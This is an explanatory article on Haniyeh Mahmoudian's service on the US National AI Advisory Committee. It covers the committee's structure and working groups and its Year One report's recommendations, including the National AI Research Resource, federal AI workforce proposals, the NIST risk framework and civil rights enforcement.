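# Haniyeh Mahmoudian on the US National AI Advisory Committee

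## How Mahmoudian was appointed and what membership involved

Haniyeh Mahmoudian is a data scientist who specialises in bias and ethics in artificial intelligence (AI). In April 2022, when she was Global AI Ethicist at the software company DataRobot, the US Secretary of Commerce appointed her as one of the 27 members of the first National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a group of outside experts that advises the President and the White House on AI. The committee's Year One report to the President, dated May 2023, set out 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions (NAIAC, 2023). The members endorse the report collectively, and Mahmoudian added no statement of her own, so any account of her contribution has to start with the committee's rules and how it divided its work.

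### From astrophysics to AI ethics

Mahmoudian holds a doctorate in astronomy and astrophysics from the University of Bonn. At DataRobot, whose software automates the building of machine-learning models, she worked as a data science researcher on privacy, bias and trust. DataRobot (2021) announced on 21 April 2021 that she would take the new post of Global AI Ethicist and lead a new Applied AI Ethics Team. The team would advise customers and speak for the company on AI ethics. Those customers included defence, intelligence and civilian agencies of the federal government, which matters for the conflict-of-interest rules she later came under.

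Mahmoudian wrote the code for statistical parity in DataRobot's platform, according to VentureBeat (2021), a technology news site that gave her its award for responsibility and ethics in AI that year. Statistical parity is a test for bias that compares how often a model gives the favourable answer to each group of people. A hiring model that recommends 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women fails the test, whatever the reason for the gap. She also wrote a feature that explains such results in ordinary language to users without technical training.

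Before her appointment, federal officials used her research into risk levels for their COVID-19 forecasts. Eric Hargan, then deputy secretary of Health and Human Services, called her work "instrumental" in keeping the simulation unbiased. She had also briefed dozens of congressional offices. These accounts come from her employer's press release and a profile of an award winner, so they are better evidence of what she worked on than of how well it turned out.

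### What Congress wanted from the committee

Congress created NAIAC in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. The Act set up a National AI Initiative to coordinate federal work on AI research, education and workforce training, with a White House office, the National AI Initiative Office (NAIIO), to do the coordinating. NAIAC was to give an outside view of the initiative's progress. It advises the President and NAIIO, and its reports also go to several congressional committees.

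Congress listed thirteen subjects for the committee in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* section. About half concern the Initiative itself: whether it is meeting its goals, how it balances its funding, how well its managers run it, whether its strategic plan helps to keep the United States in the lead. The rest range wider. They include

- US competitiveness and investment in AI research;
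- the state of the science, including progress toward artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most intellectual work);
- the workforce, including training and the loss of jobs to technology;
- ethical, legal, safety and security issues;
- accountability and legal rights;
- cooperation with allies.

The committee only advises. That section does not require the President, NAIIO or Congress to act on its recommendations or respond to them.

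Congress also wanted a first report within a year of the Act, by the start of 2022, but the committee still had no members then.

### From 487 nominations to 27 members

The Department of Commerce announced the new committee on 8 September 2021, as IPWatchdog's *Commerce Department Announces National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2021) reported the next day. A call for nominations appeared the same day as the announcement in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. By the 25 October deadline, 487 nominations had come in. The call covered both NAIAC and its subcommittee on law enforcement, a separate panel that Congress had required, so 27 out of 487 is not the main committee's acceptance rate.

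Congress had left the choice of members to the Secretary of Commerce, then Gina Raimondo. She had to seek recommendations from Congress, industry, nonprofit organisations, scientific bodies, and the defence and law enforcement communities. The committee had to include people from universities, companies in different sectors, civil society and federal laboratories, and from different parts of the country. Members had to be US citizens and could not be full-time federal employees.

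The department then carried out security and conflict-of-interest reviews of the people it had selected. Each candidate certified that they were not a registered lobbyist or a foreign agent and submitted a financial disclosure statement. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that administers the committee, released *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* on 14 April 2022. The department set the terms at three years and allowed a second consecutive term at the Secretary's discretion.

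The committee first met on 4 May 2022, in a session open to the public by webcast. Zoë Baird of the Markle Foundation resigned in October 2022 to take a position in the Department of Commerce, so the Year One report lists 26 members instead of the 27 originally announced.

### Employed by a company, appointed as an individual

The department listed each member's employer. Twelve of the 27 members worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, IBM, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Salesforce, Anthropic and DataRobot. Seven came from universities, and the other eight came from foundations, nonprofits, the trade union federation AFL-CIO and a software trade association.

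Mahmoudian was an "industry member" in the sense that she worked at DataRobot, but she did not hold a seat for the company or for the software business. Congress asked for members who represented a range of expertise and perspectives, and did not reserve a place for any company. According to NAIAC, the Secretary selected members "in their individual capacity", for their own qualifications.

Members were special government employees, meaning outside experts who serve the government part-time and follow federal ethics rules while they do. They received no pay, though the law allows travel expenses. The main ethics rule bars members from taking part in a federal matter in which they, their spouse, their minor child or their employer has a financial interest. For Mahmoudian, the obvious risk was a conflict involving her employer, DataRobot. If the committee had taken up a contract that DataRobot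 was bidding for, for example, she would have had to withdraw from the discussion and the vote.

The rule is harder to apply to general policy. It covers matters of general applicability as well as disputes and contracts with named parties, and a recommendation that agencies test their AI for bias might well help a company that sells bias testing. The rule allows exceptions and waivers, and it is hard to see how a committee with twelve company employees could have discussed AI policy without them. So the ethics rules offered real protection against a member steering business to an employer, but they could not remove the broader stake that every AI company has in how the government buys and regulates AI.

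Members who mentioned their membership in a public statement made in a personal capacity had to add that the views were their own and not those of NAIAC, NIST or the Department of Commerce. An interview with Mahmoudian is therefore evidence of her own views rather than an explanation of the committee's text, even where the subject is the same.

### Five working groups, and her place in two

The committee divided into five working groups, which gathered information and drafted proposals. Each ordinary member joined two. The chair, Miriam Vogel of the nonprofit EqualAI, and the vice chair, James Manyika of Google, belonged to all five because of their positions and are not included in the numbers below.

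| Working group | Main question | Led by | Members | Mahmoudian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership in Trustworthy AI | How to develop, assess and govern AI that people can trust | Victoria Espinel | 11 | no |
| Leadership in Research and Development | How to keep the US lead in research, and what to invest in over the long term | Ayanna Howard and Ashley Llorens | 9 | yes |
| Supporting the U.S. Workforce and Providing Opportunity | How to prepare present and future workers for AI | Trooper Sanders | 9 | yes |
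| U.S. Leadership and Competitiveness | How the government should organise its own AI work | Yll Bajraktari | 9 | no |
| International Cooperation | How to align policy and standards with allies | Keith Strier | 10 | no |

Mahmoudian's colleagues in the research group included Jack Clark of Anthropic, Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon Web Services and the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg of Cornell. Her colleagues in the workforce group included Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, Sayan Chakraborty of the business software company Workday and the law professor Frank Pasquale. At its public meeting in October 2022, the committee heard from a panel of outside witnesses on each subject. The research panel covered fair access to research and the gap between universities and industry. On the workforce panel, the teachers' union president Randi Weingarten and two other speakers discussed how AI was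 affecting jobs such as nursing and teaching.

Surprisingly, Mahmoudian was not in the "Trustworthy AI" group, though its subject closely matched her job. She had built bias testing at DataRobot, and the committee's definition of trustworthy AI included managing harmful bias. That definition came from the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that NIST published in January 2023, and also required AI to be valid and reliable, safe, secure, accountable, explainable, protective of privacy, and fair.

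The committee did not explain the assignments in its report. But the trustworthy AI group was already the largest of the five, and several of its members did work similar to Mahmoudian's. Paula Goldman oversaw ethical use at Salesforce, Christina Montgomery oversaw privacy and trust at IBM, and Navrina Singh and Liz O'Sullivan each ran a company that sold tools for managing AI risk. Reggie Townsend, who led the data ethics practice at the software company SAS Institute, was also outside the group. The group's size and its members' similar work may be enough to explain Mahmoudian's absence, which is not evidence that colleagues doubted her expertise.

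Mahmoudian's assignments changed after the first year, when the committee reorganised its groups. A January 2025 copy of NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* page lists her as co-chair of the AI Futures group, with Ramayya Krishnan of Carnegie Mellon University. That group's hearings led to NAIAC's *Findings* (2023) on the potential future risks of AI. The new group on rights, trust and safety again did not include her.

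### How drafts became a consensus text

For the first several months the groups mostly collected information. They read earlier commissions' recommendations and existing law, and heard from federal departments, researchers and members of the public, who had sent 51 written comments by March 2023. Each group then drafted material, and the full committee deliberated on it. The final text presents the consensus of all the members, though according to its acknowledgements it does not necessarily give the complete opinion of any one member or their organisation.

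This limits what anyone can attribute to Mahmoudian. She belonged to the nine-member groups on research and on the workforce, so she presumably had more to do with those proposals than with the ones on diplomacy. But the proposals do not name their individual authors, and the chapters do not correspond exactly to the groups. The report has four themes, while the committee had five groups, and several proposals on organising the government's AI work, which was the competitiveness group's subject, appear under trustworthy AI.

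The report includes personal perspectives signed by ten of the committee's 26 members. Chakraborty, Clark, Espinel, Goldman, Susan Gonzales and Montgomery wrote individually, while Janet Haven, O'Sullivan, Ballantyne and Pasquale wrote a joint statement that criticised the report's approach to rights. Mahmoudian did not sign one, and neither did fifteen other members, including Vogel and Manyika, who had signed the opening letter instead. Since most members did not contribute, we can infer very little from her absence about whether she fully agreed with the report.

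### When her term and her job at DataRobot ended

Marzette (2022), in *UC San Diego's David Danks Appointed to National AI Advisory Committee*, gives 15 April 2022 as the first day of Danks's three-year term, and Mahmoudian's presumably began on or about the same day. A January 2025 copy of the NAIAC page lists her as serving from April 2022 to April 2025, so the end date was scheduled. The page recorded no early departure for her, although it gives end dates in early 2024 for Chakraborty and Pasquale. Whether she received a second term is not public. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page, updated in July 2026, offers the names of current members only on request.

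The date Mahmoudian left DataRobot is less certain. The Org's *Haniyeh Mahmoudian*, a profile on a site that publishes organisation charts, gives September 2024. The same profile lists her as Global AI Ethicist from June 2019, almost two years before DataRobot created the post, so its dates may be unreliable. The NAIAC page of January 2025 still lists her at DataRobot, and that page does reflect other members' job changes, such as Strier's move from NVIDIA to AMD. An undated author page at DataRobot also gives her old title, but companies often keep such pages up after people leave. The latest dated document that places her there, and that no other source contradicts, is the member list in NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* on AI safety, from May 2024. She was therefore at DataRobot when the committee wrote the Year One report, and very probably for at least a year afterwards. September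 2024 is a plausible departure date, but no stronger source confirms it.

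## The report's recommendations on research and the workforce

Mahmoudian served in the working groups on research and on the workforce, and the Year One report has a chapter on each. The two chapters contain five of the report's 14 objectives and nine of its 24 actions, all proposed by the committee collectively. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a plan to give researchers shared computing power, data and tools, has the clearest later history of these proposals. A federal task force had already written the plan when the committee endorsed it. A pilot began in 2024, and the government was still expanding it in 2026. Most of the other proposals in these chapters had no visible effect.

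### Whether AI is the right tool

The first research objective was to support sociotechnical research, which studies a technology together with the people, institutions and culture around it. NAIAC argued that no one can predict a technology's impact from its technical properties alone. For example, a model that reads X-rays accurately in the laboratory may be useless in a hospital if its warnings arrive after the doctor has decided on a treatment.

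Sociotechnical researchers also ask whether AI is an appropriate way to deal with a problem, and how it compares with other technologies and non-technical measures. If a benefits office has a backlog of claims, for example, a technical study might compare two models for sorting them, while sociotechnical researchers would also consider a shorter form or more staff, and might conclude that the office doesn't need a model.

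The committee described how researchers combine interviews, usage logs, audits and historical records. They look for unexpected uses and consequences, consult the people the technology affects, and evaluate it in the setting where people will use it. The committee argued that without such work, developers are more likely to produce systems that fail in deployment or repeat old patterns of discrimination.

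The committee also claimed that early research had shown "significantly more positive outcomes" when developers used sociotechnical methods. It cited a conceptual paper by Deirdre Mulligan and Helen Nissenbaum, a book by Safiya Noble on search engines and a book by Karen Levy on the surveillance of truck drivers. These works are good evidence that technologies have social effects their designers overlook. But none of them compares projects that used sociotechnical methods with similar projects that didn't, so they can't show how much the methods help.

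The committee asked for reusable methods and standard measurements that developers could adopt quickly and widely. Much of the value of sociotechnical research, however, comes from studying one setting closely, which is slow. It may be possible to have both, but the committee does not explain how in its report.

### From a public hearing to tasks for three agencies

The sociotechnical proposal is the easiest to trace from evidence to recommendation. It goes back to the October 2022 public meeting. Vogel later explained in a Brookings panel discussion, transcribed as *The Future of AI* (2023), that each working group had invited its own experts to that meeting. The witnesses on trustworthy AI were Renée Cummings of the University of Virginia, Kadija Ferryman of Johns Hopkins University and Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore.

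The research chapter cites this panel for three points:

- AI should serve values beyond efficiency and cost savings.
- The government had no system for identifying sociotechnical research within its AI funding, so it did not know where such research was happening or how much it was spending on it.
- The impact of the research needed to be more visible.

The footnotes credit the panel as a whole, so it is not clear which witness made which point.

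These witnesses spoke on the trustworthy AI group's subject, but the proposal appeared in the research chapter. Four members (Janet Haven, Ayanna Howard, Jon Kleinberg and Liz O'Sullivan) belonged to both groups, which may be how it got there. Data & Society's *Response to the White House OSTP Request for Information on National Priorities* (2023) also called on the government to strengthen the country's sociotechnical knowledge, but this was not independent support, because Haven headed the research institute and Gilman was an affiliate of it.

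Members began discussing proposals for the report at their next meeting, in North Carolina, and debated a draft in public on 25 April 2023. In the final version, they recommended "broad, substantial investments" in sociotechnical research, without giving an amount, and divided the work among three agencies:

- **The National Science Foundation (NSF)**, which funds much of the country's academic research, would pay for basic and applied work on methods. Community organisations and underrepresented groups would be able to take part. This part of the proposal also calls for studies of AI that influences human behaviour, and for prizes and career grants to make the field more attractive.
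- **NAIIO**, the White House coordinating office, would support research on AI governance. The aim was to help policymakers use new evidence about how AI systems affect people.
- **NIST** would build social considerations into the testing of AI. It would produce clear, repeatable measurements that are not too burdensome to use, and then standards based on them.

The report's research chapter mentions existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, in NAIIO's share of the work. The committee wanted researchers to identify risks to civil rights and civil liberties and new forms of harm to society from automation, "including existential risks". It also asked for research on legal safeguards and ways to test systems for safety. The chapter does not define existential risks, estimate how likely they are or propose a separate programme for them. The committee therefore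 thought in May 2023 that the government should support research on the subject, but we can't tell from the phrase how worried Mahmoudian or any other member was.

It is hard to tell whether sociotechnical research grew after the report, because there is no system for identifying spending on it in federal budgets. In NAIAC (2024), a summary of its own impact, the committee listed recommendations that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had put into practice. Sociotechnical research is not among them, but the committee presented them as examples rather than a complete list.

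Some later policy went against the proposal. From April 2025, NSF cancelled many grants that the Department of Government Efficiency considered too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. The cancelled grants included work on detecting deepfakes, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026). It is unclear how many funded sociotechnical research, but the committee had specifically asked NSF to widen participation by underrepresented groups.

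### An observatory for AI research

The second research objective was to create an AI Research and Innovation Observatory. According to NAIAC, the government lacked basic information about its own AI work, including how much it spent on AI research and where agencies were using AI. One reason is that agencies often don't label AI work as such. If a cancer project develops a new AI model, for example, the agency may record the project only as medical research.

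The observatory would have three functions, the first of which was measurement. It would develop common labels so that agencies reported their AI projects and budgets consistently, and it would track research in universities, companies and other countries.

The observatory's second function would be to analyse federal data together with existing outside studies to find areas that were progressing rapidly and areas that researchers were neglecting. It would then work out what kinds of support had helped neglected areas to advance. For this, the committee suggested "sandboxes", controlled settings for testing an AI system on real or synthetic data under different regulatory requirements.

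The third was to inform expert panels and individual agencies, which largely set research priorities separately and, the committee thought, needed a shared picture of the field. The observatory would brief them informally and publish its findings at least once every three years, ideally more often.

AI can change a great deal in three years, and the committee noted how much public awareness had changed "in the last few months alone". Stanford University was already publishing its AI Index, a broad survey of the field, every year. The committee acknowledged the overlap but said a government publication would have more authority and a broader perspective. A better argument for the observatory is that outside analysts cannot produce good figures on federal AI work while agencies label it inconsistently, and only the government can fix the labeling.

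The committee suggested that NSF or NAIRR could host the observatory but did not choose between them, and it proposed no budget. The government does not appear to have created the observatory. The closest existing body is probably the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST. Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026) describes a bill that would authorise CAISI to promote voluntary standards and create testbeds. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a House committee advanced a separate bill to establish the centre in law. Standards and testbeds overlap with part of the observatory's work but would not replace a survey of federal AI research. Neither bill has a known connection to NAIAC's proposal.

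### The National AI Research Resource

The third research objective was to build NAIRR. A federal task force had approved a detailed plan for it in January 2023, four months before the Year One report. The task force found that many students, nonprofits, local and tribal agencies, startups and small businesses lacked access to the computing power and data needed for advanced AI research. NAIAC endorsed the plan and urged the White House to work with Congress to carry it out.

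The committee also warned against "further centralization of power within industry". If the government rented all the computing from one or two large cloud companies, it would strengthen the firms whose dominance had made the resource necessary, and researchers would depend on those firms' prices and terms. The committee therefore supported, "in the strongest terms", the task force's idea of spreading the supply among different providers and rotating them. The warning is somewhat more credible because employees of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell cloud computing, sat on the committee that agreed to it.

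NSF launched a NAIRR pilot in January 2024. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan senators renew their push to codify NAIRR* traces the pilot to Biden's 2023 executive order, and NAIAC counted NAIRR among the recommendations that the order had put into practice. The committee had recommended NAIRR, but that does not show that it caused the pilot. The task force's plan already existed, and members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill to establish NAIRR in July 2023.

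After two years, the pilot had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with help from 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. NSF reported that the number of research projects had passed 800 by September 2026. These figures show that researchers wanted the resource, but not how much computing each team received or whether it was enough to compete with research at large companies.

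NSF also chose a permanent operator for NAIRR, the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will receive $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*). The centre will coordinate the organisations that supply computing and data, run a single national portal, and train and support users. The award pays mainly for this coordination, so NAIRR will still rely on its partners for much of the computing.

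NAIRR's legal position is less secure. Government Executive described it as becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure, while MeriTalk, covering the new centre, noted that the pilot still lacked permanent status. Both can be true because NSF has made a long-term commitment, but Congress has not established NAIRR in law. Four senators tried again to do so on 29 April 2026 with the U.S. Senate's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), which went to the Commerce Committee.

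It is debatable how far NAIRR has followed the committee's warning about industry. With 28 private contributors, it is much closer to the distributed model than it would be under a contract with a single cloud company. But they include NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the House version of the bill would fund NAIRR through donations from industry and federal agencies instead of new appropriations. A resource that depends on donations from the largest AI companies is not much of a "true alternative" to the industry they dominate.

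The committee also wanted NAIRR to support sociotechnical research. The five projects that NSF highlighted after two years concerned crop pests, cancer treatment, the security of AI coding assistants, the internal workings of language models, and AI's ability to tie and untie knots. None was mainly about AI's effects on society, so they give no sign that sociotechnical work became a priority. However, they are a small sample of several hundred projects, and NSF presumably chose them for their appeal.

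### Better data on jobs and skills

The workforce chapter has two objectives, and the first concerns the job statistics that the Department of Labor and the states collect. These come largely from surveys and give a useful national picture, but they are often too slow and too general for a worker or a training college that wants to know which skills local employers need now. NAIAC thought AI would worsen this problem by changing jobs faster. It also wanted to help employers hire for skills rather than degrees, which requires good information about skills.

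The committee recommended that the department modernise the system to provide real-time state, regional and local data. It said the department should also report which jobs AI was likely to affect and which skills might help people who lost their jobs. The department should study gig workers too, and follow the Census Bureau's privacy rule, which allows the data to be used only for statistics and forbids publishing anything that identifies a person or business.

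To illustrate the cost, the committee cited the government's existing request of $673.4 million for the Bureau of Labor Statistics in the 2023 budget year, about 15% more than the $587 million under a temporary funding law. Both figures cover the whole bureau, not just the work of modernising the data. The committee asked the department to keep requesting "robust support", with extra money for state computer systems, but did not name a figure.

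Most of this was already under way. The department's own advisory committee had called for better local data after the COVID-19 pandemic, and the department had begun planning pilot programmes with the states. NAIAC acknowledged in the title of its recommendation that it was supporting an existing effort. No later improvement in the data can be traced to the report.

Two members of the workforce group discussed the proposals in Brookings, speaking for themselves. Reggie Townsend of SAS Institute said that finding out what skills workers had and would need was "a necessary first step" for the government. Susan Gonzales, who runs a nonprofit that teaches people about AI, said that public debate had concentrated on schoolchildren and PhD students and neglected people already in work. The chapter only partly addresses her concern. Five of its six actions come under the second objective, an AI-capable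 federal workforce, so it offers most private-sector workers little beyond better data.

### Training and hiring civil servants

The committee argued that the government was badly short of people who understood AI. One agency had told federal auditors in 2021 that it had more than 2,000 open positions requiring digital skills. The government paid less than the private sector, and its hiring and security clearances took too long. The committee wanted the government to train new civil servants, retrain existing ones and bring in outside experts for short periods.

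The report's most ambitious proposal was a United States Digital Service Academy, an accredited university modelled on the military academies. The first class would have 500 students, who would have to serve five years in government in return for their education. If their degrees took four years, agencies would wait at least that long after the academy opened for its first graduates. To train more people, the committee proposed an agreement with existing colleges under which graduates would have to serve five years in federal, state, local or tribal government.

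For short-term help, the committee suggested a civilian National Reserve Digital Corps. Its members would keep their ordinary jobs and work for the government for up to 38 days a year as advisers, instructors or developers. They would be special government employees, as Mahmoudian and her colleagues were on NAIAC.

The ideas for both the academy and the corps came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had published its final report in 2021. NAIAC credited the commission and broadened the plans. It wanted the academy to teach sociotechnical subjects and public administration as well as technical ones, and it wanted AI ethicists and sociotechnical researchers in the corps.

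The committee made a similar change to the commission's proposal for new federal job categories, which agencies use to define positions and recruit for them. The commission had proposed categories for software development, software engineering, data science, knowledge management and AI. NAIAC added sociotechnical roles, including AI ethicists, who would work on subjects such as civil rights, workplace safety and health equity. Mahmoudian's own job title matches one of these roles, but that is not evidence that she proposed the addition.

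The committee recommended incentives for existing employees to study AI and related subjects, including sociology and ethics. It also wanted a basic course for federal workers on what AI can and cannot do, similar to Finland's *Elements of AI*.

There is no sign that the government created the academy, the college agreement, the reserve corps or a job category for AI ethicists. NAIAC did credit Biden's executive order with recruiting and developing federal AI talent, which was the broader goal. But some of the programmes the committee wanted to strengthen did not last. In March 2025, the General Services Administration closed 18F, a team of technologists that built software for other agencies. A newer programme, Tech Force, aimed in 2025 to hire 1,000 technologists but had hired only 10 by May 2026, according to a Nextgov/FCW headline linked from Kelley (2026), *Lawmakers propose AI framework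 that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Tech Force has no known connection to NAIAC, but its slow start suggests that the hiring problems the committee described persist.

### Easier immigration for AI experts

The last workforce action was to make it easier for foreign technology experts to come to the United States and stay. According to Georgetown University figures that NAIAC cited, people born abroad made up more than half of the US AI workforce and about 66% of the country's AI graduates. Yet the H-1B, the main work visa for skilled professionals, was capped at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with graduate degrees, and the government chose among applicants by lottery. Because of per-country limits, some Indian applicants also waited decades for permanent residence, although Indians made up 38% of AI graduate students.

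The committee placed this recommendation under the federal workforce, which is odd, because most civil service jobs are open only to US citizens. Companies and universities would have gained much more from it than federal agencies. The recommendation was also vague, because the committee explained the problems with the caps and quotas but did not propose new numbers or a new type of visa.

NAIAC later listed clearer and more modern immigration pathways for AI experts among the results of Biden's executive order. The order could simplify procedures, but only Congress could raise the visa caps because they are set in law. Policy moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when President Trump issued a proclamation requiring a $100,000 payment with many new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country.

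## The report's recommendations on trustworthy AI and international cooperation

The chapters on trustworthy AI and international cooperation contain nine of the Year One report's 14 objectives and 15 of its 24 actions. Mahmoudian was in neither working group on those subjects, so she is connected to these proposals only as a member who joined the consensus.

The committee discussed a public draft on 25 April 2023. The final report is dated May 2023, and NIST announced it on 22 June in *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report*. Both versions have four themes: trustworthy AI, research, the workforce and international cooperation. MeriTalk, which covered the draft as the finished report, counted 13 objectives and 23 actions. The committee apparently added one of each before the final version, so the lower figures that still circulate describe the draft.

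### Trying out the NIST framework

In its first recommendation on trustworthy AI, NAIAC asked the White House to encourage federal agencies to adopt NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) or something similar. The framework covers an AI system's risks from design through to everyday use. As a first step, the President would issue an executive order directing at least three agencies to put the framework into practice. Within a year, they would report on the difficulties, the benefits and whether other agencies should follow. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management, or another suitable body would then review the results.

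A pilot makes sense for guidance this general. NIST wrote the framework for any country, industry or use of AI, so an agency has to work out what it means for a particular system, such as one that flags suspicious benefit claims. "Profiles" help by adapting the framework to a particular setting, such as hiring or housing. A pilot at three agencies with different work could have shown how much adapting was necessary and what it cost. But the committee did not propose a measure of success, and an agency can follow every step of a risk process without reducing the harm its AI does.

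The committee also wanted private companies to use the framework. It suggested training for small businesses, conditions on federal funding, and OMB guidance to ensure that government contractors had adopted the framework or an equivalent. The OMB guidance would make the voluntary framework nearly compulsory for companies that depend on federal contracts.

### Who would be in charge

NAIAC thought the White House was badly equipped to lead on AI. NAIIO had been without a director since August 2022. For most of its existence it had relied on the equivalent of three full-time employees on loan from other agencies. The Biden administration had also never filled the post of Chief Technology Officer. The committee asked the President to fill both posts immediately and to give NAIIO at least six full-time permanent staff.

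The report also proposed a new Chief Responsible AI Officer and a new Emerging Technology Council. The officer, based in OMB, NAIIO or another office, would make sure that agencies applied the principles of trustworthy AI and followed a common strategy. The council, possibly chaired by the Vice President, would bring together cabinet secretaries and senior White House officials. It would give equal weight to civil rights, the economy and national security, which separate White House offices usually handle.

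The White House may not have needed all of these proposals. The committee itself complained that several offices already made technology policy and that their work overlapped. It described its proposals as alternative ways of organising leadership, and suggested that the council might be temporary, until NAIIO was stronger. Yet it listed each one as a separate action and did not rank them. A President who accepted the whole list would have added two more coordinators to the offices whose work already overlapped.

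The report also argued for more money for NIST. In the 2020 law that created NAIAC, Congress authorised more than $1 billion for AI work at NIST and three other agencies in the 2021 budget year, with larger sums to follow. Authorising money only permits Congress to provide it later, and Congress did not provide the full amount. NIST had still produced the AI RMF, but the committee said the agency lacked the funds to build testbeds for evaluating AI systems and to teach businesses how to use the framework.

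### A senior official in every agency

The chapter reports that many agencies had not carried out earlier presidents' orders on AI. A 2019 executive order required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI. Of 40 cabinet-level departments and independent regulators, 36 had published no plan. A 2020 order required agencies to publish inventories of their own AI uses, and about 80% of the 220 agencies it might cover had not published one.

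These figures come from a Stanford study by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho. It was not an outside audit, since Ho was a member of NAIAC and the committee thanked the other two for supporting its work. The 80% figure is the least reliable, because the 2020 order did not make clear whether an agency with nothing to disclose had to publish a notice. Of 23 large agencies known to have a significant use of AI in 2020, 13 had published no inventory, and this narrower count avoids most of that problem. The missing regulatory plans are good evidence of poor compliance, but little evidence of how well those agencies used AI themselves.

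The committee blamed weak leadership. Agencies had to name someone to carry out the 2020 order, but they could give the job to junior staff with no power to make decisions. NAIAC therefore recommended that each agency have a senior official for AI, either a new Chief AI Officer or an existing technology chief with added authority and staff. This person would

- decide whether an AI tool was appropriate in the first place;
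- oversee its development and use;
- check that purchases met the agency's principles;
- represent the agency in dealings with the White House.

NAIAC also proposed that the President issue an executive order requiring agencies to designate the official, and that OMB follow with a memorandum on how to choose and empower that person. A 2018 law had set a precedent by requiring agencies to appoint chief data officers, for whom OMB had issued similar guidance.

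Each agency would also write its own AI strategy, which should include asking vendors for evidence to support their claims. When an agency tested an AI system, it would compare the results with those of its existing process. This comparison is useful because even a quite accurate system can do worse than the staff it replaces.

### Small organisations and civil rights

Unlike large companies, charities and small manufacturers usually can't afford a department for responsible AI. To help them, the committee proposed a task force of four federal agencies. The task force would set up a jointly funded public-private body to develop and test practical methods, train people and, where appropriate, advise and evaluate. The body would publish all its materials free under open licences. Industry would not set its agenda, and most projects would have to respond to needs that the public and affected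 communities had identified. The committee did not give a budget for the body.

The civil rights proposal was more specific. US discrimination law already applies when an employer or landlord uses AI, but a rejected applicant rarely knows what data the system used or how it treated other people. Government investigators often can't find this out either, even though they may have to convince a court that discrimination plausibly occurred. The Justice Department's budget documents listed one attorney for its programme on civil rights and AI, although the department had asked for 24 full-time employees, including 15 attorneys.

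NAIAC backed that request for at least $4.45 million and suggested fellowships and temporary assignments to bring in technologists. It also asked the government to determine whether wider use of civil investigative demands would help against algorithmic discrimination. These demands let an agency compel a company to hand over documents or answer questions during an investigation, and the department could already use them in antitrust cases and in cases of fraud against the government. Asking only whether they would help is cautious, given how much of the chapter's argument rests on companies' ability to withhold evidence.

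### Working with other countries

The committee wanted other governments to use the AI RMF too. NIST and the State Department would translate it, hold workshops at international institutions and give foreign governments technical help. The European Union was then preparing its AI Act, which also sorts AI systems by risk. A shared vocabulary could make it easier for regulators to cooperate and for American companies to comply with foreign rules, a commercial benefit NAIAC openly acknowledged.

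More generally, the committee recommended treaties, support for existing groups such as the OECD and the G7, and possibly AI summits, particularly with countries in the Global South and Asia-Pacific. It wrote that the agreements the United States had already made could help to reduce "direct and existential risks of harm", but again did not define existential risk.

The other three proposals were for particular institutions:

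- **A climate coalition.** The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the State Department would lead a group of countries using AI for climate and sustainability. Existing climate models work well for the whole planet but poorly for local effects, which are what a regional government needs to know. The committee acknowledged that training large AI systems itself uses a lot of electricity and water.
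- **More money for technology diplomacy.** The State Department had created a Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in April 2022 and an office for a special envoy on critical and emerging technology in January 2023. NAIAC asked for more funding for the bureau to hire, train and keep staff, but named no amount.
- **A Multilateral AI Research Institute.** NSF would run it with the State Department, from at least one physical centre in the United States. Founding members would be allies such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Congress would provide at least $60 million over five years.

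The institute was the best developed of the three, largely because the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and Stanford researchers had already proposed it. The committee pointed out that NSF could establish it without a new law. It did not say which countries would join the climate coalition, what the coalition's first project would be, or how much it would cost.

### Four members wanted rights to come first

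Four members published their objections while the report was still a draft. In *Member Perspective* (2023), Haven and O'Sullivan, joined by Frank Pasquale and Amanda Ballantyne, welcomed many of the recommendations but thought the committee had concentrated on immediate, tactical problems. Each of the four shared a working group with Mahmoudian.

Four members had wanted the committee to base its work on a framework of rights, such as the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights that the White House science office published in October 2022. The final report cites the Blueprint several times, and its introduction lists beliefs very close to the Blueprint's principles, including protection from algorithmic discrimination and recourse to a human when a machine makes a decision. The four members called the references to the Blueprint "insufficient".

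The disagreement is easy to miss because nobody on the committee argued against rights, but a risk framework and a rights framework can lead to different decisions. The AI RMF lets an organisation adapt its guidance to the organisation's own tolerance for risk. Suppose a welfare office uses AI that speeds up most payments but wrongly cuts off a few people. A risk manager may decide that the benefits justify the errors if the office keeps them rare. Someone who starts from rights will first ask whether each of those people got an explanation and a fair chance to appeal, however well the system does on average. The two approaches can work together, and the committee wanted both kinds of protection, but it built its main proposals around the risk framework.

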